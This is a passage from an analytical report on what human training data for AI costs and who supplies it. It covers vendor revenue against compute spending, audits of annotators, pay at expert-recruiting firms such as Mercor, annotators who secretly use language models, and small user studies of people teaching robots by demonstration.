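These accounts probably make human data look cheaper and easier to obtain than it is. Published counts leave out work that a team paid for but did not use. *Decoding Alignment* notes, for example, that in 2022 Anthropic dropped every pair for which the annotator had expressed only the weakest preference. Budgets rarely separate annotators' pay from the vendor's share or the researchers' time.

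Failures are even harder to find. The one at Hugging Face is public because a former employee wrote about it in his newsletter, and he tells much the same story in his book without naming the company. A group that asked for a price and gave up leaves no record, so project accounts can't show how often the shortage stops work.

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no one has yet released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He adds that many new teams leave out human data and rely on AI feedback or on reward models that others have trained.

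### Whether people cost more than computing

Because developers don't itemise their spending, outsiders have tried to infer it from what vendors earn. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang, 2025) adds up estimates of the 2024 revenue of the main labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compares the total with the computing cost of the final training runs of leading models released in 2024. It lists six, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The vendors' revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

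A vendor's revenue is what its customers pay, so the method is reasonable in principle, but the two totals cover different things. The revenue total covers a full year of purchases, including data for experiments, for testing models and for models that were never released. The computing total covers only the final run of each model and leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge. If final runs made up less than about 32% of what these developers spent on computing for research and training, computing cost more than human data after all.

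The vendor revenue and computing figures also cover different customers. Scale AI also sold labels for self-driving cars and military projects. Some of its contractors worked on Google's chatbot Bard, but none of the six models that Zhu and Kang name is Google's, so the comparison may include Google's payments for data but not its computing. Other omissions make human data look too cheap. For example, vendor revenue excludes the wages of Google's own annotators.

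The ratio of 3.1 could be too high or too low, so it doesn't establish which cost was larger. Lambert's figures for Llama 2, which are rough and a year older, suggest that preference data was the smaller part of that project's cost. Writing in Interconnects in 2024, he still thought developers could regard human data as cheap compared with chips.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, but total spending can't have grown that much. Scale AI's annualized revenue was about $250 million in early 2022 and $750 million in late 2023, according to a *Forbes* report quoted in Interconnects. Even if Scale had earned only $250 million in 2023 and the other vendors nothing, an 88-fold rise would mean $22 billion in 2024, whereas Bloomberg put Scale's revenue for that year at about $870 million. Zhu and Kang attribute most of the growth factor to Mercor, whose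 annual recurring revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. The 88 is probably an average of the companies' separate growth rates that gives small and large companies equal weight.

Vendor revenue is becoming an even less direct measure of what developers pay for demonstrations and judgements. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* describes the industry's move from labelling large datasets to later stages of training, including environments where AI agents practise tasks. An environment may contain much expert work, but it is also software that a developer can reuse.

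Zhu and Kang's two examples of single models are more relevant to small groups. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, learned from 600 examples with $360 of computing. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing. Zhu and Kang assume that a human-made example costs $100, which puts the data at $60,000 for SkyRL-SQL (167 times the computing cost) and $14 million for MiniMax-M1 (28 times). For MiniMax-M1 at least, this is what people would have charged to produce the data, not what the developer is known to have paid. The computing figures cover only the last stage of training, since both projects started from existing models.

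For SkyRL-SQL, data would still cost more than computing even if the true price per example were far below the assumed one. The two would cost the same at 60 cents per example, which pays an annotator on $20 an hour for 108 seconds, hardly enough time to write and check a difficult database query. For MiniMax-M1, the break-even price is $3.57, which pays for nearly 11 minutes at $20 an hour but only two minutes of a specialist's time at $110. A group that starts from a free model and needs new examples from people can therefore expect to spend more on the people than on computing, though the balance may differ at the largest companies.

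## Surveys and market reports on who annotates, at what pay and how well

Academic papers contain more detail about annotators than company reports do. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) collected what 1,603 papers on language technology disclose about the people who labelled, rated or wrote data for them. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published between 2018 and 2025 in six of the field's main venues for 34 terms, such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each of the 1,995 papers they found and recorded how the annotators were recruited, how many there were, their training, their pay and other details. Because one paper may use students for one task and crowd workers for another, they counted annotation tasks rather than papers, and found 2,667. In about half of these, people were evaluating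 a model's output rather than building a dataset, so the counts cover more than training data.

### Who annotates for researchers

| Annotators | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 46.7% | 25.0% | 31.3% |
| Other named groups, such as students, experts, hired assistants or colleagues | 32.2% | 53.1% | 47.1% |
| The papers' own authors | 6.7% | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| A mixture | 1.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
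| Not stated | 13.1% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

The number of tasks done by crowd workers rose from 358 to 476, while the number done by other named groups quadrupled, from 247 to 1,009. The share of tasks that need only general knowledge or a command of the language fell from 58.5% to 32.2%, and the share done by people with specialist knowledge rose from 19.2% to 37.2%.

This looks like growing demand for qualified annotators, though "specialist" here includes trained linguists and language researchers, whom universities can easily find. Some of the change may come from researchers asking colleagues. In papers that disclose whether annotators were paid, about a quarter of tasks were unpaid in both periods.

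The figures on recruitment are among the least reliable in the audit. To test the model, 12 researchers filled in the same form by hand for 41 papers and settled their disagreements. The model's answers matched theirs 79.9% of the time overall but only 59.4% of the time on recruitment. Some of the mismatch comes from the papers themselves, since two researchers reading the same paper agreed on recruitment only 66.2% of the time. Errors this large probably don't explain why the crowd workers' share nearly halved, but the 9.4% for authors could easily be several points out. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that authors who judge their own models' output often don't report doing so.

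Papers report training for only 18.7% of tasks, even though the audit counted practice rounds and trial tasks as training. The true share is probably higher, because the audit recorded a "no" when a paper didn't mention training. When a paper reports poor agreement between annotators and doesn't mention training, readers can't tell whether the researchers hired the wrong people or gave the right people too little help. Stiennon and colleagues' experience with summaries suggests that too little help is common. Papers give a specific pay rate for only 28% of tasks.

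The audit is an example of what qualified annotators cost. The 12 researchers were two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six doctoral students and two master's students. Their time cost about €6,300, or €103 for each of the 61 papers they attempted. They dropped 20 of those papers, mostly because they could not settle how many tasks a paper contained or because it contained too many. The model cost €8,300 for 1,995 papers, or €4.16 each, whereas doing the same by hand would have cost about €206,000.

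The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The researchers' time included two independent readings of every paper and discussion of the differences, and their answers were needed to measure how often the model was wrong. Their test also left out many of the most confusing papers, which the model still had to process in the full collection.

### Four sources of labels for the same sentences

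The audit shows who annotates but not who does it well. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compares crowd workers, students, an expert and a language model on the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier of two tasks, the annotator decides which aspects a sentence judges (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and whether each judgement is positive, negative, neutral or conflicting. The harder task also requires marking the exact words that name the aspect. For "The soup was cold", the annotator records "food, negative" in both tasks and also marks "soup" in the harder one.

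The crowd workers were 30 German speakers from Prolific, who each labelled 200 sentences for £9 an hour, the same rate as in PRISM. Three people labelled each sentence, and the majority vote determined the final label. The students, from computer science and related subjects, worked in the same way for course credits. The language model, Gemma 3, received 30 worked examples and labelled each sentence five times, with the final label also chosen by majority vote. The expert was a doctoral student with experience of this kind of labelling.

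Donhauser and colleagues then trained or prompted four models per task with each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences that two experts had labelled. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the four models. An F1 score falls when a model misses a correct label or adds a wrong one, and 100 is perfect.

| Source of labels | Easier task | Harder task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
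| Crowd workers | 82.1 | 57.0 | Up to two days per task | About 41 pence per sentence |
| Students | 82.2 | 61.4 | Several weeks | Course credits |
| Gemma 3 | 81.8 | 62.5 | – | At most about a quarter of a US cent per sentence |
| Expert | 82.7 | 65.1 | Several hours, revising existing labels | – |

The source of the labels hardly matters on the easier task, so a group with little money could use any of the four. On the harder task, the expert's labels gave a score 8 points higher than the crowd workers'. Crowd workers often marked phrases that were too long, or split one phrase into several. Majority voting can remove one person's mistake, but if three people mark three different stretches of text, none has a majority and the label is lost. The crowd workers' dataset therefore also ended up with fewer labels.

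On the easier task, two students misread the instructions and marked every aspect that a sentence did not mention as neutral. Agreement fell to about 50% in two of the five batches, yet models trained on the students' labels did as well as the others, probably because the two students who understood the instructions outvoted the one who did not. The researchers then added a warning to the crowd workers' instructions, which were therefore slightly better than the students'.

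The crowd work cost about £828 for both tasks, including platform fees, and produced 6,000 judgements. Even if there had been no fees, the workers can't have spent more than about 55 seconds on each judgement. A large commercial model would have cost about 36 US cents per sentence, close to the price of three crowd workers, so using a model saves money only if the model is small.

These results are weak evidence about medical or legal work, because understanding a restaurant review takes no specialist knowledge. The expert's advantage was knowing the labelling rules, such as where a phrase begins and ends. A longer training session might have taught the students most of those rules, whereas a doctor's knowledge would take years to teach. The test also favoured the expert, who had worked on the original dataset and accepted 1,333 of its labels unchanged, revising 92 and removing 10. The experts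 who wrote the test answers followed much the same conventions. Nobody measured what labelling from scratch would have cost. Gemma 3 may have had an advantage too, since restaurant reviews are a standard benchmark and its training data may have included similar ones.

Five runs of Gemma 3 agreed with each other far more than people did. On the harder task, agreement was 90% for the model, 51% for the students and 32% for the crowd workers. But the model's labels were only about as useful as the students'. Runs of the same model repeat the same mistakes, so a group that judges labels by their consistency would have picked the model over the students for no good reason.

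### What experts earn

A university that needs doctors or lawyers usually has to hire them, often in competition with AI developers. Several companies now recruit professionals for those developers, and of these, Mercor's pay is the best publicly documented. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, reports that Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers and changed its business when AI developers kept asking it for people to produce training data.

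Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She questions a model about cases from her own practice, both as a patient and as a doctor would. When an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one. Mercor's experts also grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria they write after consulting others in their field. A judge without clinical experience may not notice that an answer about a child's fever, though factually correct, can frighten a parent into an unnecessary trip to hospital.

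The pay figures below come mostly from Mercor, which wants to attract experts and to persuade customers that it has good ones. The Swedish business site Dagens PS lists many of Mercor's rates in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, and a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint adds a few more.

| Work | Pay per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Advertised |
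| Finance specialists at Mercor | $60–180 | Advertised |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Advertised |
| Poets at Mercor | Up to $150 | Advertised |
| Video editor at Mercor | Up to $45 | Offered to one worker, who accepted |
| All experts at Mercor | $111 or about $125 | Averages from its website and its chief executive |
| Experts on LinkedIn's trial marketplace | Up to $150 | Reported by Dagens PS |
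| AI trainers in general | $31 | Mercor's average of figures from job sites |
| Labellers working in Swedish | €26 or more | Promised by one recruiter |
| Data labellers | As little as €3 | Workers' posts on LinkedIn |

Doctors and annotators paid €3 an hour are both called "AI trainers", so average pay for AI trainers doesn't help a group much with its budget unless it needs the same mix of people.

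Buyers also pay more than the experts receive. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's annualized gross revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, and the company pays out more than $4 million a day. At that rate, experts receive about $1.46 billion a year, and a customer pays about $137 for every $100 that reaches an expert. An average hour then costs the customer about $150. The earlier example of 10,000 comparisons assumed $110 an hour plus 30% overhead, or $143, so its total of $626,000 is realistic for average experts but too low for most doctors. The estimate is rough because the revenue and the payments may refer to different months.

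The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that 30,000 contractors share the $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or 1.2 hours of work a day at the average rate, which comes to a little more than eight hours a week. Together they do the work of about 6,300 full-time employees. Some work much more, such as a former motoring journalist interviewed by the Wall Street Journal who spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising news articles written by models. Many others must therefore work only an hour or two a week, perhaps alongside a job.

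Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, claims in the post *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". This larger number is hard to reconcile with the figures above, because $4 million a day split among five million people is 80 cents each. The five million is probably the number of people who have signed up, so it gives buyers little indication of how many specialists, such as cardiologists, will be available next month.

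### Screening and the claimed shortage

Mercor screens applicants with a 20-minute structured video interview conducted by an AI system, according to Contrary Research. The news site Bianet reports that such interviews analyse candidates' speech, including pacing and the number of "ums", and that Mercor publicly claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants.

A low acceptance rate can reflect a large number of unsuitable applicants as well as high standards. Mercor pays $250 for referring a successful candidate, which has helped to fill LinkedIn with its job advertisements. If the advertisements doubled the number of applicants without adding any good ones, the acceptance rate would halve and the quality of the people hired would stay the same. Fluency in an interview is at best indirect evidence that a lawyer can spot a flawed contract. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT was a more direct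 test, because candidates did samples of the actual work and researchers graded them.

Mercor's chief executive also says that AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply. Taken literally, this means buyers cannot get most of the qualified work they want, even at more than $100 an hour. But he sells that work, and his claim covers one company's unfilled orders, not the number of experts in the world. A developer that places the same order with three firms would be counted three times in such figures.

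The acceptance rate also makes the claim odd. A company that rejects 98 or 99 of every 100 applicants while leaving most orders unfilled must be getting the wrong applicants or failing to recognise the right ones, or possibly both. On Reddit, Bianet found people with doctorates and experienced AI trainers who could not get a contract and saw no pattern in who did. A company could also have too few dermatologists and far too many general writers, in which case a single ratio of demand to supply is not very informative.

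Supply seems able to grow when there is money to pay for it. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that annualised gross revenue from AI training at Handshake, originally a job site for college graduates, rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, found from financial documents that Mercor depends heavily on the developers of large models. If Handshake is similar, most of its AI training revenue also comes from customers far richer than a university group. A small group therefore has to match what those developers pay, or offer something else that experts value, such as being named in a published dataset.

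### Work that stops without notice

Workers describe a shortage of work. 凤凰网 reports that a writer it calls Katya took a job through Mercor after losing her content-marketing work to AI. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for a good answer, and each task took hours. She liked the work and the pay, but the project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes between signing the contract and the first briefing.

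Bianet's account of a communications specialist, identified as Victoria, shows how a buyer can end up with too many annotators. The client cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the workforce on the project tripled. New tasks disappeared within seconds, and she spent unpaid hours refreshing the screen. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total of 3 over her last two weeks, and she left after a little over two months. Someone who waits an unpaid hour for each paid hour earns $30 an hour on work advertised at $60.

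Reporters hear more from people with complaints, and most of these workers asked for pseudonyms, so their accounts can't show how common such treatment is. Others are content, including a lawyer who told the Wall Street Journal that she uses the work to fill slow months and finds it rewarding. Complaints about unpaid waiting have also reached the courts. Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement over this and other grievances, including treating workers as contractors rather than employees.

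These conditions affect the quality of the data as well as the workers. If people who have learned a project's instructions leave because their hours fall sharply, the next batch goes to newcomers. Time limits also encourage quick judgements, and an expert who stops to look up a drug interaction may lose the pay for the whole task.

A small group may be able to compete by offering steady work. According to Bianet, Yandex, the Russian search company, pays its experts much less than Mercor but has a reputation for steadier work and helpful team leaders. One consultant stayed on a Yandex project for two years, until it ended without warning in an email to all 30 members of his team. A university that can offer 20 doctors three predictable hours a week for a year might keep them at below-market pay, though none of these reports tests this.

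### A rising standard

The supply of people who qualify also shrinks as models improve. In 2021 or 2022, a careful graduate could find plenty of mistakes in a model's answer to a school physics question. A better model gets that question right, so finding its remaining mistakes takes harder questions and someone who knows the answers. By 2023, Meta's team had found that Llama 2's answers were often as good as those the company's annotators wrote.

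Suppose an expert paid $110 an hour needs ten minutes to check one answer. If the model is wrong one time in five, finding a mistake takes 50 minutes on average and costs $92. If it is wrong one time in fifty, finding a mistake takes more than eight hours and costs $917. If the expert notices only half of the mistakes, both costs double. The true cost probably rises faster than this as the model improves, because the remaining mistakes are also harder to recognise.

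To avoid paying for all those correct answers, companies ask experts to write questions that the model will get wrong. Dagens PS describes this as the main job at Mercor, whose experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems and then correct the model's answers. Such work can quickly become obsolete. The same article reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT and gets the answer in half an hour.

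A professional mathematician can thus fail to find a model's weaknesses in his own subject. This is one man's account, told second-hand, and it doesn't include how often this happens or how many of his problems the model still can't solve. Mathematics is probably an extreme example, since automatic checks let models practise on many problems without a human judge.

Experts elsewhere still find much to correct. The lawyer in the Wall Street Journal's story said the work had taught her AI's limitations. Chiao, the emergency doctor, sometimes gets answers she would not have thought of, and at other times has to make an answer safe. She contributes more by judging what a worried patient will do after reading an answer than by knowing facts the model lacks. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with Mercor's chief executive, suggests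 that the market is moving in a similar direction. Its introduction calls "knowing what good looks like" the scarcest resource, and the two men discuss why AI developers need grading criteria more than raw text.

The standard for annotators is therefore rising faster in some subjects than in others. In subjects with checkable answers, a doctorate may soon not be enough to find errors in a short problem. Where quality depends on experience and taste, more people remain qualified, but they are harder to identify because two good doctors or poets may disagree. The research papers in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit also shifted towards specialists. This is weak support, since the researchers who tested the audit's form agreed on annotators' level of expertise only 52% of the time.

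### Annotators who use language models themselves

Better models also make it tempting for annotators to let a model do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a classifier that recognises machine-written text. The study was small, and summarising makes cheating easy, since a worker can paste the text into a model and copy out the result.

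Later evidence is thinner but suggests that the problem persists. Donhauser and colleagues told their students and crowd workers not to use outside help but could not rule out that some had used a language model. On the harder task, at least, the crowd workers probably did not all copy from the same model, because they agreed with each other only 32% of the time, whereas five runs of Gemma 3 agreed 90% of the time. If annotators start copying from one model, their agreement will rise, and a supervisor who watches only agreement will think the data has improved.

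High pay and careful selection don't stop annotators from using AI either. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to criticise the AI, though the story gives no number. Mercor requires contractors to install software that tracks their time, partly to prevent this. Small groups would find such monitoring harder to run, and it may put off the experts they most need.

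For the buyer, a judgement copied from a model is worse than a careless one, because the buyer pays a person's rate for what a model could already produce. If the contractor consults the same model that the project is trying to correct, the copied judgement may well mark that model's mistakes as correct, and the buyer will have paid an expert's wage for training data that reinforces them.

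## User studies with people who teach robots and agents

Teaching a robot usually requires the robot or a simulation of it, while labeling sentences requires only a browser. The teacher also has to produce movements, so they can't paste in a language model's answer as a sentence annotator can. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of teaching with people they could recruit nearby.

### Recording a demonstration

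A robot demonstration records, step by step, what the robot sensed and which movement followed. Suppose the task is to put a cup on a shelf. With remote control (teleoperation), a person steers the arm using a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a similar device. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) also describes kinesthetic teaching, in which the person holds the arm and moves it through the task, and learning from video of people using their own hands. Instead of using bare hands, the person can pick up the cup with a handheld gripper, which has a pair of mechanical fingers like the robot's and a camera that records the movement.

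| Method | Skill it needs | Equipment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Turning an intended movement into joystick or controller movements | Robot or simulator, controller | Beginners are slow and make control errors |
| Guiding the arm by hand | Moving a jointed arm smoothly | A robot that is safe to push | The person and the robot have to be in the same place |
| Handheld gripper | Doing the task with two mechanical fingers | Gripper with a camera | The robot's arm may not be able to follow the same path |
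| Video of a person's hands | Doing the task normally | Camera | Software has to work out the hand's movements, and forces are invisible |

All of these methods require the teacher to be able to do the task. A nurse who can fold a bandage by hand is qualified to teach with the method in the last row of the table, but may not be qualified to use the one in the first row.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, asked 40 untrained passers-by in the atrium of a university building to use a remote-controlled robot arm to take a topping from a shelf and pour it over ice cream. Each person gave one demonstration, watched a replay and rated it in two ways. Each visit took about 15 minutes, so the 40 demonstrations took ten hours of participants' time, much of it spent on things other than moving the arm.

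The recordings were uneven because people solved the task in different ways, made control errors and tried things out. Yu and colleagues argue that such recordings are closer to what a robot would get from ordinary users than the clean ones experts make in laboratories.

### Letting the learner ask

If demonstrations are scarce, the learner could ask for the ones it needs most. In *Give Me an Example Like This*, Hou and Eiben (2024) tested this with 18 people recruited through campus posters and paid with a €10 gift card. The participants used a joystick to steer a simulated object to a fixed goal without hitting obstacles. After up to five minutes of practice, each participant taught in three ways, in varying order, and gave 60 demonstrations or an equal number of recorded steps each time.

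In one condition, participants chose the starting positions themselves and finished their demonstrations before training began. In another, when the learner was unsure in the middle of a practice run, the program reset the scene to a few moments earlier and gave the participant control. The third used Hou and Eiben's own method, EARLY. At each step of a practice run, the learner compared its prediction of future reward with a revised prediction one step later. It then requested a complete demonstration from the starting position of the recent run with the largest average difference between the two.

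With EARLY, the learner reached expert-level performance after about 54,000 practice steps on average, compared with 69,000 with interruptions and 93,000 when participants chose the starting positions. Participants spent 46% as much time with EARLY as they did when choosing the positions, and 28% as much as they did with interruptions. They also found EARLY less mentally demanding than either. The condition with participant-chosen positions used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, which may explain part of EARLY's lead over it.

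The timings help show how much longer a person needs to answer a question about the learner's situation than to record an ordinary step, which Li and Zhang's calculation left open. For the same number of recorded steps, the interruptions took 1.6 times as long as self-chosen demonstrations and 3.6 times as long as requested ones. Both ratios are far below the factor of 20 in the earlier example, so a person's answers can be quick enough to make correction worthwhile. However, this simulation reset itself, whereas with a physical robot somebody has to put the cup back each time.

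Nine of the 18 participants spread the starting positions of their demonstrations evenly, two picked at random, three began evenly and then switched to random positions, and four looked for critical positions, such as those with several equally good routes. All 18 had some experience of machine learning, seven of them extensive experience, but their choices still differed from what the learner needed. Technical knowledge evidently doesn't make someone a good teacher of a particular learner, so a group that recruits only engineers may be excluding people for little benefit.

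### Starting near the goal

*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou and Eiben, 2025) tested a harder task with 26 people, again recruited through campus posters for a €10 gift card. Eight had no experience of machine learning. Participants used a joystick to make a simulated robot arm push a small cube around an obstacle to a goal. One group taught with a curriculum, in which the learner first asked for demonstrations that started close to the goal, then gradually made the task harder by moving the starting point further back. The other group taught with EARLY.

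The curriculum group had a median of 5 failed attempts while recording ten successful demonstrations, and the EARLY group had 11. In the cost formula, these are acceptance rates of about 67% and 48%. The curriculum group also needed only 39% as much time. A demonstration that starts near the goal is shorter and leaves less room for error, so these differences don't mean that the group's members had become more skilful. A team short of labour still saves time, provided the robot learns as much from the shorter recordings.

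Participants also chose ten starting positions before the guided stage and ten more after it. The median improvement in success rate between robots trained on the first set and robots trained on the second was 15 percentage points in the curriculum group and zero in the EARLY group. More than half of the curriculum group said they had started to choose situations of increasing difficulty themselves. The median final success rates were 90% in the curriculum group and 0% in the EARLY group, but each group's recordings were used with that group's own training method, so the gap reflects both better teaching and a better algorithm. No group practised without guidance, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the joystick.

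Many participants complained about the joystick, and Hou and Eiben suspect that it hid any difference in workload between the two methods. Someone who fails a third of the time with a joystick might still be able to push a cube around an obstacle by hand.

### Teaching one preference at a time

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) asked people for feature traces, which are smaller than demonstrations. For example, if a robot carries a coffee cup over a laptop and its owner pushes the arm away, the robot can't interpret the push unless it has a measure of distance from the laptop. The owner can teach this measure with a feature trace, by moving the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance.

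Each position on the trace should be closer to the laptop than every later one. In tests on a real robot arm, an expert's traces had 39 positions on average, and a trace of that length gives 741 comparisons between pairs of positions (39 × 38 / 2). These comparisons are much less informative than 741 separate judgements because they all come from one movement, but the person only has to make that one movement.

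Twelve people then taught three measures (distance from a table, a laptop and a person) with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a cursor instead of moving a real one. Beforehand, they watched a video, read a manual and saw the results of a practice round. Their measures were far more accurate than random ones and not significantly worse than the researchers' own. With so few people, this doesn't establish that they taught as well as the researchers, and Bobu and colleagues expect some loss of quality. Rewards built from the participants' measures were still more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's full demonstrations on the real robot, although an expert supplied the corrections used to combine the measures.

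Bobu and colleagues studied 12 people from the campus community, all with a technical background. The participants were between 18 and 30, and 11 were men. Bobu and colleagues warn that the results apply only to this population. The researchers also told participants what to teach, whereas an owner unhappy with a robot's behavior has to work out what the robot is missing.

### What a campus sample can establish

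Small samples are normal in this field. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, found that the studies they surveyed generally used fewer than 20 people. A study in which 18 people each try three methods can detect a large difference between the methods, but it is too small to estimate what share of the public could teach a robot. If all 12 people in a sample succeed, the failure rate among similar people could still be as high as 22%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The sample is even less informative about people unlike those in it, such as warehouse workers or elderly patients.

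Researchers' time probably limits the size of the samples more than participants' pay does, because researchers had to build the simulation, get ethical approval and run the sessions. Gift cards for both of Hou and Eiben's studies came to €440 in total. Each person in the 2025 study produced 40 successful demonstrations, at 25 cents each. The studies show that a university can find people to teach a simple simulated task for about an hour, but not whether it could find people who would stay for months, use a physical robot or know a trade that students don't.

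### Simulated teachers

Many researchers avoid recruiting people. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, user studies are difficult and expensive, so researchers choose tasks with a known score, such as games, and let a program give the feedback. This simulated teacher picks whichever attempt scores higher. Its feedback is instant and unaffected by fatigue, so it is useful for comparing algorithms under identical conditions.

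Real people make mistakes, and the usual way to imitate this is the noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann model:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

Suppose a robot can carry a cup around a laptop (reward 2), past its edge (reward 1) or straight over it (reward 0). The probability that the teacher chooses a given path is exp(β × reward) for that path, divided by the sum of exp(β × reward) over all three paths. The higher β is, the more reliably the teacher picks the better option.

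| β | Around the laptop | Past its edge | Over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use.

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner (2023) argues that the Boltzmann model is too simple because people differ from each other, act differently in different settings and change as they teach. A doctor may judge a medical assistant's advice more carefully than a phone user judges an app's. If fatigue lowers a teacher's β from 3 to 1 during a session, the chance of choosing the best route falls from 95% to 67%. A learner that still uses a β of 3 will treat the later mistakes as stronger evidence of the teacher's preferences than they are.

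Other human errors don't fit any positive value of β, because the model always makes the best option the most likely choice. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a case in which people judged a robot from flat video and couldn't see depth, so the robot learned a reward that didn't match the intended behaviour. Other departures from the model can help. People often give credit for progress towards a goal, which may explain why human feedback sometimes worked better than the program's in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

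Bobu and colleagues instead use β to detect when the robot lacks a measure. When a person's push makes no sense under the robot's current measures, the estimate of β falls and the robot asks to learn a new measure. A careless push would look much the same, so the method depends on people correcting the robot deliberately.

Hou and Eiben (2024) ran the same navigation task with a path-planning program as the teacher, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives the approximate number of practice steps the learner needed to match the expert.

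| How the learner got its demonstrations | Program as teacher | People as teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for complete demonstrations (EARLY) | 40,000 | 54,000 |
| Interruptions during practice | 80,000 | 69,000 |
| Starting positions chosen at random by the program, or freely by people | 97,000 | 93,000 |

The order of the methods stayed the same, but EARLY's advantage shrank from 50% to 22% over interruptions and from 59% to 42% over unrequested demonstrations. Hou and Eiben ran the study with people only on this task, the easiest of the three.

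The algorithm tests in the 2025 study used stored recordings by one skilled person in place of a live teacher. EARLY succeeded about 40% of the time on the cube task with these recordings, but its median success rate was zero with the demonstrations that participants chose after guidance. The conditions differ, since the learner requested demonstrations from the recordings, while participants picked their own starting positions. Still, a skilled person's recordings probably make a method look better than it would with ordinary users.

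This limited evidence suggests that simulated teachers can reasonably be used to choose between algorithms but are a poor basis for budgeting for human teachers. Using them also encourages researchers to count labels rather than the hours people spend teaching.

### Large datasets or live teaching

Baraka and colleagues argue that enthusiasm for massive, pre-collected datasets is pushing aside research on robots that learn while they interact with people. They define learning as interactive only if the robot's behaviour also influences what the person teaches, which excludes projects that record their data before training begins. They expect any robot to need further teaching after delivery because homes and users differ.

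They also doubt that robotics can copy the methods behind language models, which train on trillions of examples. Recording a trillion camera frames at 30 a second would take more than 1,000 years. Human teaching is full of errors and contradictions, and the hidden labour of cleaning it up is too slow for live learning. Not every robot will have powerful computers or a reliable connection to them.

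A trillion frames is about 9.3 million hours. At $20 an hour, wages would come to $185 million, before equipment and rejected recordings. A very large company could pay this, but a university could not. If robots need that much data, most groups will depend on data that others share.

Baraka and colleagues developed their case in workshops for researchers who work on live teaching, and they don't measure how much research the datasets have displaced. Kim Baraka also co-authored both of Hou and Eiben's studies. The claim that live teaching has been neglected is therefore an informed opinion from people with a stake in the answer, but the argument about cost doesn't depend on that claim.

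Supporters of scale can point to the language model InstructGPT, which needed relatively few example answers because GPT-3 had already learned from a vast amount of text. If robots work the same way, a large dataset will reduce what each user has to teach, and a nurse might show a robot a new task five times instead of sixty. The count of frames may also exaggerate the problem, since a robot can start from a model trained on web text and images instead of learning everything from robot recordings. Recordings can also be reused, and universities have begun to pool theirs. However, Baraka and colleagues accept that records of live interaction are of limited use for training, so each new learner needs its teachers' time again.

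The two approaches are compatible, and Baraka and colleagues see a use for large models. The disagreement is about how much teaching a robot still needs after it has learned from a large dataset, and whether ordinary people can provide that teaching. Hou and Eiben's experiments can't settle this because their learners had not first been trained on a large dataset.

### Less skill and less equipment

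Handheld grippers and first-person video could supply large datasets without using a robot for every hour of recording. Cooks or warehouse workers, who are already qualified for their tasks, could wear cameras during normal shifts. Researchers would then need to find willing employers and workers, and to protect the privacy of everyone recorded.

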